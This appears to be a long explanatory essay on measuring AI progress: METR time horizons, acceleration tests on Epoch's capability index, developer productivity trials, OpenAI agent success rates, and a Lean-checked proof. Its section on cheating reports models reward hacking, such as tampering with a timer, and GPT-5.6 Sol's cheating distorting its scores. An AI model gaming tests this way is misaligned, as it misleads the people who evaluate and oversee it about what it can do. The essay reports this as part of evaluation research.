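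A model can get a longer 50% horizon by occasionally failing easy tasks, because of how the curve is fitted. When METR altered Claude Opus 4.6's results so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours. Without the few failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve was steeper and reached 50% at a shorter task length. METR also found that giving all models one common slope predicted results on unseen tasks better than estimating a slope for each.

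A few tasks can change the result substantially. About 15% of METR's tasks are public. When METR left them out, the 50% horizons of most models changed by 5–10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's dropped to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the difference came from RE-Bench, which includes a problem that Claude Opus 4.6 always solved and Claude Opus 4.5 never had. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR thinks the success was real and that the large drop shows how much the result depends on a few tasks.

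The critique *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks were in the range of lengths that mattered for the leading models of 2025. One or two more successes would noticeably lengthen a model's time horizon, and a developer could try to get them by training on similar machine-learning and cybersecurity problems. The resulting gain would be hard to tell apart from general improvement, since developers already have commercial reasons to train on such problems.

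METR considers task selection the largest source of error, often a factor of two in either direction. But that error affects all models in much the same way, because an unusually easy set of tasks lengthens every horizon. Kwa and colleagues were therefore more confident in the slope of the trend than in any single model's horizon. This argument is weaker for the newest models, whose horizons depend on a few long tasks that barely affect those of older models.

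### When the model cheats

A model can pass a test without doing the task. For example, a model asked to make a program run 30 times faster might tamper with the timer instead. Researchers call this reward hacking, because reinforcement learning rewards whatever earns a passing score.

METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to find suspicious attempts. Several people then review each flagged attempt and decide whether to change its score. When METR enlarged its suite in January, it also revised or removed tasks that were confusing, wrongly scored or easy to hack.

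When METR catches a model cheating on a task, it still has to decide how to score the attempt. Counting it as a failure may understate the ability of a model that could have solved the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding the attempt could also bias the results, because models may cheat most on the tasks they find hardest, and the remaining tasks would then be too easy.

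In June 2026, METR's estimates of the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from about 11 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the model's cheating. A shallow curve of success rate against task length helps explain the wide range. With Claude Opus 4.5's slope, raising the curve enough to turn a 40% chance of success into 60% quadruples the horizon. If the disputed attempts are mostly on the longest tasks, a different scoring rule can move the 50% point far beyond any task in the suite. The upper figure is an extrapolation, since nobody had given the model a 270-hour task.

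### Objections and METR's replies

Witkin's *Against the METR graph* mainly criticizes the tasks as unrealistic. A program must be able to score them, which rules out work that calls for value judgements. None of the tasks involves cooperating or competing with anyone else, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few penalize a single mistake. Witkin concludes that the chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers.

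METR accepts the description, and Witkin takes much of his list from Kwa and colleagues. They tested how much this matters by rating their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether a task is novel or its environment changes. Among tasks of similar length, models did worse on the messier ones. But performance improved at a similar pace on messier and tidier tasks, with no sign of a plateau on the messier ones. This is decent evidence that ordinary messiness lowers models' performance without slowing their improvement. It isn't conclusive, because even the messiest tasks had to be suitable for automatic scoring.

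For its *Research Update* (2025), METR gave an agent real issues from large open-source projects and compared automatic scoring with a fuller review of the code. According to METR's tracker, performance "drops substantially" under the fuller review, so code can pass its tests and still be unfit for use.

Another criticism concerns the people whose times set the scale, whom Witkin calls an exceedingly small and biased sample. They were also new to the code they worked on. In an experiment on METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer to fix problems than the people who maintained it. The models performed as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. At those ratios, a task that takes a contractor 16 hours would take a maintainer between 53 minutes and 3 hours 12 minutes.

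METR replies that people should read a horizon as what a new hire or freelancer could do in that time. That is reasonable, but much less impressive than the usual reading of the chart. Overstated human times would affect the trend less than the level. If every human time were ten times too long, correcting it would delay each milestone by just under two years if horizons double every 207 days, or by one year if they double every 3.6 months. The trend would be wrong only if human times were overstated by a larger factor for longer tasks. They might be, because familiarity with a project could save a larger share of the time on a week's work than on a ten-minute repair, but METR's experiment was too small to tell.

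*Misplaced panic over AI progress*, a critique of the Claude Mythos Preview result by the cognitive scientist Marcus, objects mainly to the 50% bar. Marcus considers unreliability the central weakness of generative AI, and a chart that requires only 50% success doesn't test for it. He adds that the model had not exhausted METR's tasks, because it would still fail many of them if the required success rate were 80% or 95%.

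METR answers that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more very short tasks, and that the result would be sensitive to any broken ones. It expects the trend to be similar, since the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, with doubling times of 207 and 204 days according to Kwa and colleagues. The 50% bar also looks less lenient given that METR's professionals succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts on the longer tasks. But Marcus is right about what a 50% success rate means in practice. An employer who can't tell good work from bad without redoing it gains little from that rate, and nobody has measured whether horizons at 95% or 99% are growing as fast.

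Marcus also credits much of the recent progress to the tools around the models, such as code interpreters and software that checks answers. METR measures the models and tools together. When it switched to a different harness, o3's horizon on the original tasks fell from 94 minutes to 78, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. Those changes are small compared with the growth since 2023, but both harnesses gave the models tools, so the comparison can't separate the tools' contribution from the models'.

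METR's tasks nearly all involve software. METR reports similar exponential trends in other fields, but from very different starting levels, and expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. A single figure for the length of task AI can complete is therefore misleading, even if METR's software measurements are perfect.

### The November 2026 update

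On 20 November, METR addressed the limited length and narrow range of its earlier tasks with a new suite, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The suite includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, as well as more open-ended work, some of it chosen because automating AI research would require it.

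The exponential trend continued on the longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. METR's earlier chart showed a doubling about every four months. This difference is weak evidence of further acceleration, given how much a change of tasks moved the doubling time in January.

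The new tasks were essential for measuring Astra because every task in the old suite was shorter than a 40-hour working week. But longer tasks are harder to time people on. Timing three people on each of 30 week-long tasks would take 3,600 hours of skilled work, more than METR collected for the whole original suite. Estimating the times is more practical, but estimates were already a weak point when the longest tasks took 30 hours. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a further reason for caution, since it puts agents' success rate in October at 46% on research tasks of only two to four hours.

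The tasks that need judgement produced a different result. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to an MIT Technology Review account summarised in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). To design a good test, a model has to decide what is worth measuring and foresee how the test could mislead, and no program can check either. The verdict depends on the researchers' standard for usefulness, and the rejected designs could include near misses as well as hopeless ones.

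In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The task required them only to recognise good reasoning, not to invent any. The failure matters for AI research because an agent that can't tell a strong argument from a weak one will also struggle to choose between research plans, however quickly it can carry them out.

A likely reason for the gap is that reinforcement learning relies on checkable answers, and the value of a research direction, for example, may take months to become clear. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the new tasks, told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended work.

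The 3.6-month doubling time doesn't apply to this kind of work. It comes from tasks with a human completion time and a clear standard of success. A model that produces no useful test designs also has no meaningful time horizon for designing them. METR will have to give later models the same judgement tasks before anyone can say how fast that ability is improving.

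## Testing whether progress has sped up

METR's doubling times have shortened, but they cover different years and tasks, so comparing them can't show how much of the apparent acceleration is real. A better test is to take one series of scores, measured the same way throughout, and check whether it fits a single steady rate or one that changed partway.

### Fitting one line or two

The simplest description of a series is a straight line, where t is time in years, a is the starting level and b is the number of points gained per year:

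score = a + b × t

To allow for a change of pace, an analyst adds a term that stays at zero until a break date k and grows afterwards:

score = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − k)

The slope is b before the break and b + c after it, so a positive c means acceleration. For time horizons, analysts use the logarithm, so a straight line means a constant doubling time.

The bent line always fits at least as well as the straight one, because random scatter alone will make some bend look useful. Analysts therefore charge the bent line for its extra flexibility. Two common scoring rules are

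AIC = n × ln(RSS/n) + 2p

BIC = n × ln(RSS/n) + p × ln(n)

Here n is the number of data points, RSS is the sum of the squared gaps between the scores and the line, and p is the number of quantities the analyst must estimate. The straight line needs two, and the bent line needs four (a, b, c and k). Lower values are better.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* applies this test to ECI scores from December 2021 to December 2025. It uses only the 17 of 149 models that set a record on release, and tries 5,000 possible break dates. A break on 8 April 2024 fits best. The record score rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year afterwards. That is an increase of 85% in the rate, though the headline figure is 90%.

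Adding a bend to the straight trend line lowered the AIC from 48.8 to 43.6 and the BIC from 50.4 to 47.0. These values imply that the straight line already explained about 94% of the variation in the scores, and that the bend removed about 42% of the remaining squared error. Epoch AI converts the BIC difference into a Bayes factor of 5.7. For someone who had thought the two descriptions equally likely, that makes the probability of the bend about 85%.

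Even that may overstate the evidence for a speed-up, because the formulas treat the break date as an ordinary estimate, although the program tried thousands of possibilities and may have found a date that fit well by chance. Epoch AI also repeated the comparison on 2,000 random resamples of the record-holders, and the bent line scored better in about 90% of them on AIC and 80% on BIC. The data therefore favour some acceleration, but the speed-up could plausibly be anything from 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the break could fall anywhere between March 2023 and August 2024.

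The same method finds a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons in October 2024. This agreement is weaker evidence of a general speedup than it seems, because the two series test many of the same models and both measure performance on work that a program can check. If developers began training harder for that kind of work, both would accelerate even if other abilities kept improving at the old rate.

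### A bend in April or a jump in September

Reasoning models are the obvious explanation for the change, though OpenAI released the first of them in September 2024, after the last plausible break date in Epoch AI's test. The test fits a line that can change slope but can't jump suddenly, which may explain the mismatch in dates.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) allowed for a jump. The researchers compared eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity on a finite date. They fitted each to the early data, measured its errors over the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. This is a harder test than fitting past data, because a flexible curve can fit that data closely and still forecast badly.

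Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best forecasts on three of four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. The result also held up in a check for release frequency, which matters because many small releases in quick succession can look like faster progress.

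By September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that reasoning models were improving by 14 points a year and other models by 6. On the day the first reasoning models came out, its fitted lines stood at about 137.3 for reasoning models and 132.6 for the others, a jump of 4.7 points, or roughly nine months of progress at the old rate. Extended backwards, the lines cross in early February 2024. A trend line that doesn't allow for a jump has to steepen near that date to reach the higher level in time, so a break in spring 2024 is compatible with a cause that arrived in September 2024.

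If progress jumped once and then settled at a steady rate, the acceleration may already be over. In the September data, the record score rose 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5 and 14.9 from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5, which shows no second speed-up. But o1 came out only three months after o1-mini and scored six points higher. Starting from o1 instead lowers the first rate to 11.5 points a year, and the data then appear to show a second speed-up.

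Epoch AI doesn't claim to have settled the shape of the curve. On individual measures, several continually steepening curves forecast nearly as well as a trend with a break. The break also can't show which of the changes labeled "reasoning" mattered most, because they arrived within months of each other: more computing per answer, heavier use of reinforcement learning, and models that write out intermediate steps.

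The fourth measure, based on the coding benchmark WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. The measure also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a real change. Still, this result fits the idea that progress sped up most where developers could train models against automatic checks, and the three measures that did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics.

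### How one model changes the answer

All of those fits predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, the two highest scorers in the November table. The simplest way to include them is to count the points gained since GPT-5, which was released on 7 August 2025 and scored 150.

| Last model and score | Edition of the index | Gain since GPT-5 | Days | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, 167 | September 2026 | 17 | 392 | 15.8 |
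| GPT-6 Astra, 169 | November 2026 | 19 | 392 | 17.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, 174 | November 2026 | 24 | 459 | 19.1 |

More than half of the apparent speed-up came from rescoring Astra, whose score rose by two points between editions. Comparing 167 with 174 gives an increase in the annual rate from 16 points to 19 in about two months, but within the November edition, adding Claude Fable 5.2 raises the rate only from about 18 to 19. GPT-5's score is the same in both editions, although Epoch AI may revisit it.

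Whether 174 breaks the trend depends on how much models normally scatter around it. Epoch AI fitted its line to record-holding reasoning models released up to June 2026. The line predicts a record of 168.0 for 12 November, with a 90% range of 164.5 to 174.1. Claude Fable 5.2 is at the upper edge of that range, about five months ahead of the line. If the trend had not changed, a record that high would occur about one time in 20.

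Astra was also above the line, by about two points on its September score and four on its November score. Two high results in a row suggest a speed-up more strongly than one does. But Epoch AI calculated the range under its old scoring method, and a shift of a point or two would put Claude Fable 5.2 well inside it.

### Comparing doubling times

Choosing a window has an even larger effect on time horizons. These four estimates all come from METR's work on 50% horizons.

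| Doubling time | Models covered | Task suite | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 2019 to early 2025 | original | 3.4 times |
| 131 days | since 2023 | enlarged, January 2026 | 6.9 times |
| 89 days | since 2024 | enlarged, January 2026 | 17 times |
| about 3.6 months (110 days) | up to GPT-6 Astra | new, November 2026 | 10 times |

The first three figures fall steadily, as they would if progress were accelerating. But almost half of the drop from 207 days to 131 comes from METR's change of tasks in January, and the rest comes from later models and a later starting date. The newest figure is longer than 89 days, which could mean that growth has slowed a little since January. But the tasks changed again, and METR's March correction, which lowered recent horizons, would also have lengthened the January estimate.

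A single model can largely determine the growth rate measured over a short period. In the original-suite figures that Epoch AI reproduces, GPT-5 had a horizon of 137 minutes in August 2025. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max reached 162 minutes on 19 November, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 289 minutes five days later. The doubling time from GPT-5 is 440 days if measured to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and 102 days if measured to Claude Opus 4.5. Starting from GPT-4 in March 2023 narrows the gap to 200 days against 171, because the last model then has less influence on the slope.

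The choice of starting date can also mislead. GPT-4's horizon was 5.4 minutes in March 2023, and GPT-4 Turbo's was 6.6 minutes in April 2024. A trend measured from early 2024 therefore starts at the end of a nearly flat year, which shortens the doubling time. On the original suite, horizons doubled about every 173 days between GPT-2 and GPT-4, and about every 171 days between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5. On this reading, GPT-4 was an unusually large advance, and much of the faster growth later made up for the slow year that followed it.

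This reading has weak points. GPT-2's horizon was about two seconds, with an uncertainty range extending almost to zero, so the earlier growth rate is very rough. The enlarged suite also shows faster growth since 2023. Still, the example shows why an estimate that begins in 2024 is not enough on its own to prove acceleration.

### A faster frontier or a company catching up

Record scores can also start rising faster because a company that was behind overtakes the leaders. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the ECI lead changed 17 times after February 2024, and that leaders stayed on top for a median of about seven weeks. The frontier therefore can't be tracked through one developer's releases.

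Anthropic is the clearest case. It set none of the records among reasoning models until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Epoch AI's September scores make it possible to compare Anthropic's pace with the frontier's.

| Period | Anthropic's gain per year | Record's gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| February to November 2025 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5) | 10.9 points | 13.9 points |
| November 2025 to June 2026 (Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Fable 5) | 23.2 points | 17.5 points |

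Anthropic's rate of improvement more than doubled, while the record's rose by about a quarter. A user who followed only Claude models would have seen progress speed up dramatically, but much of that came from Anthropic closing a three-point gap.

The same question arose in spring 2026 over Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April but did not release to the public. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd described six months of progress in two months on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI that includes unreleased models. Progress was roughly on trend when measured by the model's estimated public ECI score of about 161. Todd suggested that the AECI contained more coding and agent tasks, and considered those tasks more relevant to AI research.

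A reader pointed out that both charts used Anthropic's data, which undermined the contrast between them. The public version was an attempt to convert the AECI scores to Epoch AI's scale, so the charts differed only in how they treated the same results. Todd also notes that Anthropic had anchored its scale to a later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet than Epoch AI uses, which makes the conversion uncertain.

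Anthropic's calculations show how much the break date matters with so few models. With a break at Claude Opus 4.5, the AECI trend became 1.86 times as steep. With a break at Claude Opus 4.6, released less than three months later, it became 4.28 times as steep, but that figure depends on little more than the jump between two models.

Todd considered four explanations for the jump:

- The result was a fluke, or Anthropic was catching up after lagging on the ECI.
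- Anthropic had increased training compute by an unusual amount. The model cost about five times as much to use, which suggested that it was about five times larger.
- Models were learning general skills, such as planning and correcting errors, that would make their horizons grow ever faster.
- AI was making Anthropic's researchers productive enough to triple the pace of progress.

He found the first two most plausible. A one-off increase in compute would bring later progress forward without changing the long-run rate. He doubted the fourth because researchers still need chips for experiments, so even a large gain in their productivity speeds up progress by much less. METR's November estimate of roughly doubled progress at Anthropic is more direct evidence about the fourth explanation, but it can't show what caused a jump seven months earlier.

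The public models that followed gave the steady trend some support. Claude Opus 4.7, released nine days after the announcement, scored 155.9 on the ECI, four points below Epoch AI's line. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June, half a point above it. Unreleased models can distort the trend even when their scores are accurate, because if a company starts announcing models months before the public can use them, advances appear earlier on the chart. Progress then seems to speed up even though the company is developing models no faster than before.

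Revenue growth can mislead in a similar way. Todd reports that frontier companies' combined revenue grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annualised 8 times in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue was growing three to four times a year and Anthropic's ten times. Suppose one company starts with revenue of 10 and grows 3.5 times a year, and another starts with 1 and grows ten times a year. Their combined revenue grows 4.1 times in the first year, 4.9 times in the second and 6.4 times in the third. Combined growth speeds up because the faster-growing company makes up a larger share of the total each year, even though neither company's own growth rate has changed.

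### Forecasts and their record

Forecasts offer a check because analysts can't adjust them after seeing the results. On 14 January 2026 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted what METR's longest 50% time horizon would be at the end of the year. The trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours. She set her median higher, at 24 hours, because recent progress might have been faster. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours and her 80th was 40.

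Claude Opus 4.6 reached a time horizon of about 12 hours in February. In March, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her earlier forecast was much too conservative, and she guessed that horizons would exceed 100 hours by December. She didn't take the 12-hour figure literally, but the model had at least sometimes solved 14 of the 19 software tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours, and it had solved four of them reliably.

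By November, according to press reports of METR's new results, GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week. Forty hours would be at the top of Cotra's January range with six weeks of the year left, but well below her March guess. The comparison is loose because the tasks had changed since January. It still suggests that the old trend underestimated the year's progress, and that extrapolating from a burst of progress in February overestimated it.

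A small play-money market forecast this year's record ECI score well. In March 2026, traders on Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* gave 170–175 a 29% chance, more than any other range, and gave a higher score about a one-in-three chance. Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174 falls in that range. The market had only a couple of dozen traders, so this is only weak evidence that AI has not advanced faster than expected.

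Forecasters disagree most about what happens once agents can finish tasks that take weeks. Cotra points out that long projects are easier to divide among several people than short ones, such as fixing one small bug. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some might act as managers and divide a project of any size among the rest. Horizons would then grow very quickly, or stop being a useful measure. She expects this to work only partly, because dividing a six-month project cleanly might take two months.

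One reply to Todd makes the related objection that being able to complete a major feature in a few weeks doesn't make a junior programmer ready to plan and guide a project with a million lines of code. On this view, the longest tasks require judgement that shorter ones don't teach, so a horizon of several weeks wouldn't automatically lead to one of several months.

These assumptions lead to different dates. Todd wrote in spring that existing trends would probably lead to something like human-level general AI and an intelligence explosion in three to four years, and that faster progress could shorten this to one or two. He also cited a model from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. With Daniel Kokotajlo's median settings, the model put takeoff about two years after AI had sped up overall progress by around a fifth. Kokotajlo more recently expected an intelligence explosion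 in 2027, which is at the early end of these forecasts.

The ECI can test the near-term part of this disagreement. If Epoch AI's fitted line still holds, the record should be about 176 in June 2027. If scores instead keep rising from Claude Fable 5.2's score at 19 points a year, the record will be about 185. That gap is wider than the usual scatter around the line, if Epoch AI scores the old and new models in the same edition of the index.

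## Comparing test results with work in practice

An employer benefits from a better model only if people get more or better work done with it. The most direct way to test this is to have the same people do similar tasks with and without AI. METR ran a well-known experiment of this kind with programmers in 2025.

### METR's trials with programmers

Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks from large open-source projects (software whose code anyone can read and reuse) that they already knew well. A random draw decided for each task whether they could use AI. They expected AI to cut their time by 24%. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, yet the developers believed afterwards that it had saved them 20%. They were wrong even about the direction of the effect, so people's own estimates of how much time AI saves them are weak evidence.

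The slowdown result is now out of date because it came from tools available between February and June 2025. METR began a second trial that August with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, covering more than 800 tasks. It published the raw results in February 2026 (METR, 2026).

| Group | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
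| Original developers who returned | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include zero, so we can't rule out from these figures alone that AI made no difference. *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) criticised posts that presented the result as an 18% productivity boost.

METR doesn't trust the figures either, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it.

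Suppose a developer's tasks are all equally long, and AI halves the time needed for half of them but makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 25%, but if the developer submits only the tasks where AI makes no difference, the trial will record no saving. METR therefore considers its estimates a likely lower bound. But the recorded times were also unreliable, since some developers worked on something else while an agent was running, and some said the quality of their work differed with and without AI.

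An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), tried to fill in the missing tasks and developers. It estimated a speed-up of about 20%, using assumptions deliberately chosen to favour a large effect. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that newer models speed developers up materially. That is probably right, but it depends heavily on interviews and on reasoning about who dropped out. METR has no reliable estimate of the size of the effect.

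### Success rates inside OpenAI

OpenAI has published figures on how often its agents complete the tasks its own researchers give them. It estimates that between March and October 2026, success without human help rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

Success varied widely by type of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures with two more from a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

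| Type of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and evaluate models | 29% |
| Writing the software that runs finished models | 25% |

Agents did better at monitoring and explaining systems than at building them. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reports the same pattern across broader categories: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

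The meaning of these rates depends on who decides what counts as a success. In its September edition, OpenAI said it used an AI agent to classify the outcomes and left out tasks whose true outcome it could not establish. This probably favours work that is easy to check, as benchmarks do. An AI judge can also mistake work that looks finished for work that is correct. TechRadar reports that some apparently completed assignments contained mistakes that took people substantial effort to correct.

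The September edition also counted some tasks as successes even though a person had intervened. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had involved at least one intervention. The two editions' rates are not directly comparable, because the November headline figures cover tasks that agents completed on their own and OpenAI had revised its method since September.

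OpenAI warns that part of the improvement may reflect changes in which tasks researchers give to agents. The success rate rises if researchers learn what agents are good at and choose more suitable tasks, but it falls if they come to trust agents and give them harder work.

### Naam's case against the test-based estimates

Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* uses company data to estimate the length of task at which agents succeed 80% of the time. His estimates are about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Google DeepMind published its data with the release of Gemini Argon, and the data cover only one period.

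Naam compares these lengths with the time horizons METR's test would probably show, which he estimates from ECI scores. His estimates are roughly six hours, 41 times as long as Google's figure, and nearly nine hours, 33 times as long as OpenAI's.

Part of the gap comes from his chain of estimates. The longest 80% horizon he cites from METR's own chart is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. That is still 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes, but less than half the gap he reports.

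Whose working time is measured matters even more, because the outside contractors in METR's experiment took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates assume the speed of its own specialists, correcting for this would shrink the 33-fold gap to about two- to sevenfold. Naam acknowledges a difference of up to tenfold. But OpenAI describes its measure only as the estimated time "a human" would take, so how much of this correction applies is unclear.

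The tasks also differ, because testers remove confusing or broken tasks from a benchmark, while a researcher may give an agent a vague or impossible request, or tools that don't work. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for such failures, which works against his own argument. He says the uncertainty in this adjustment doesn't change his overall conclusions. But vague requests are part of the job, so a success rate that excludes them would overstate how often an agent would succeed for an employer.

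His claim that real-world ability is growing much more slowly than forecast has the larger implications. OpenAI's four headline rates allow a rough check of it, using the curve METR uses for time horizons. The calculation assumes a typical length of 2.8 hours for the shorter group of tasks and 5.7 hours for the longer one.

| Required success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Doubling time |
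|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | about 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | about 19 months |

Progress looks slow at 80% success, as Naam says, but at 50% the same data imply a doubling time not far from METR's 3.6 to 4 months. The odds of success rose more on longer tasks than on shorter ones. This made the curve of success rate against task length shallower, so the task length at 80% success stayed short.

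The estimates in the 80% row are fragile because they extrapolate from tasks of several hours to tasks of a few minutes. If the October success rate on the longer tasks had been 32% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 28 minutes instead of 16. A worse result on long tasks would have made the agents look more reliable on short ones. The match with Naam's 16 minutes is also partly a coincidence, since only his figure includes an adjustment.

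How long the gap will matter depends on the growth rate. Closing a 33-fold gap takes about five doublings, or roughly two years if each takes five months and eight years if each takes 19. Naam points out that exponential growth can quickly close large gaps. His evidence shows convincingly that a benchmark horizon of several hours doesn't mean an agent can reliably do several hours of a specialist's work. The evidence that practical ability is growing slowly is weaker, because it depends on the required success rate and on only seven months of data. This weaker evidence is also limited to tasks with a recognisable outcome, whereas METR tested models on judgement tasks without one, as Kinniment and colleagues describe.

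### From written code to software people use

Even when an agent succeeds, someone usually has to check its work, combine it with other work and find users for the result. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), by He and colleagues, studied this process at a company that had set its developers a target of doubling their output. The researchers counted pull requests, proposed changes to shared code that other developers normally review before accepting.

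AI came to write about 90% of the pull requests, and the total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level. The number of human reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. If both comparisons start from the same period, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

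AI-written changes were larger than others, but the company accepted them at the same rate. That is a good sign, but accepted changes can still cause trouble later, and fewer people were checking for problems. AI-written changes also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to acceptance. He and colleagues conclude that the company kept up by letting work bypass human reviewers rather than by making them faster.

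Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the same problem through to finished products. They combined records of AI use with the activity of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers and compared changes in their activity. Their main measure was commits, or saved changes to code. Tools that complete a line of code raised commits by 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the cumulative increase to 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%.

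The gains shrank at each later stage. MIT Sloan, in its September account of the study, gives the figures for projects and releases.

| Stage | Effect of AI tools |
|---|---|
| Commits | up to 180% more |
| Projects | 50% more |
| Releases | 30% more |
| Total use of apps in four major marketplaces | no increase |

The researchers attribute the loss to human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, meaning that one is a poor replacement for the other. A standard production formula shows what this implies:

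output = (½ × AI^(−3) + ½ × human^(−3))^(−1/3)

The exponent of −3 follows from the elasticity. The equal weights are a simplifying assumption, and both inputs start at 1. Doubling the AI input while human effort stays the same raises output by only 21%. Unlimited AI would raise it by at most 26% unless human effort also increased or the production process changed. OpenAI similarly expects that the tasks hardest to automate in its own research will take up more of researchers' time and increasingly limit progress.

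Older trends can also make AI's effect on software releases look larger than it is. *So where are all the AI apps?* (2026) found that software packages created after ChatGPT's launch had 13 releases in their first year, compared with 6 for packages created in 2014. But the rate had already reached 10 in 2019, before modern AI coding tools existed. Software that automates releases is at least as good an explanation for the rise.

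Total app use is a demanding test because people have limited time for apps, and a new one may only draw users away from an old one. App store data also leave out software that people write for themselves or their employers. Zvi reports that Eli Tyre used AI to build software in two months with 70 hours of screen time. Claude Fable estimated that the same work would previously have taken at least 7,000 hours. That would be at least a hundredfold saving, but a model's estimate of its own usefulness needs at least as much checking as the developers' estimates in METR's trial. Marketplace data can't show how common such private gains are.

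### Mathematical proofs

The strongest results outside tests come from mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which had been open since 1859, states that all non-trivial zeros of the zeta function have a real part of one-half. If that is true, the standard estimate of how many primes lie below a large number x is never wrong by much more than √x × ln x.

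Alpöge released about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Lean's kernel, a small program, checks every step against basic logical axioms. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that the full proof is too long for any person to check, so Lean's check is the closest thing to confirmation available for now.

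That verdict came the next day. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean community and the maintainers of Mathlib, its library of formal mathematics, certified that the statement and the proof were correct. They ran several independent checkers, because a bug in one is unlikely to appear in all. They also checked an inert copy of the proof, so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

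A correct formal proof could still prove a different statement from the one intended. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that reviewers used two comparison tools to confirm that Alpöge's statement exactly matched the definition already in Mathlib. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, separately confirmed that all 175,187 files passed and that the five main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms. The verified results include the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family related to the zeta function, but not for all L-functions.

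The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. The delay is not a sign of an error, because the institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Mathematicians still have to understand the proof's ideas, and Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has released a draft explanation to help them. Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the proof to 76,000 lines, according to Zvi.

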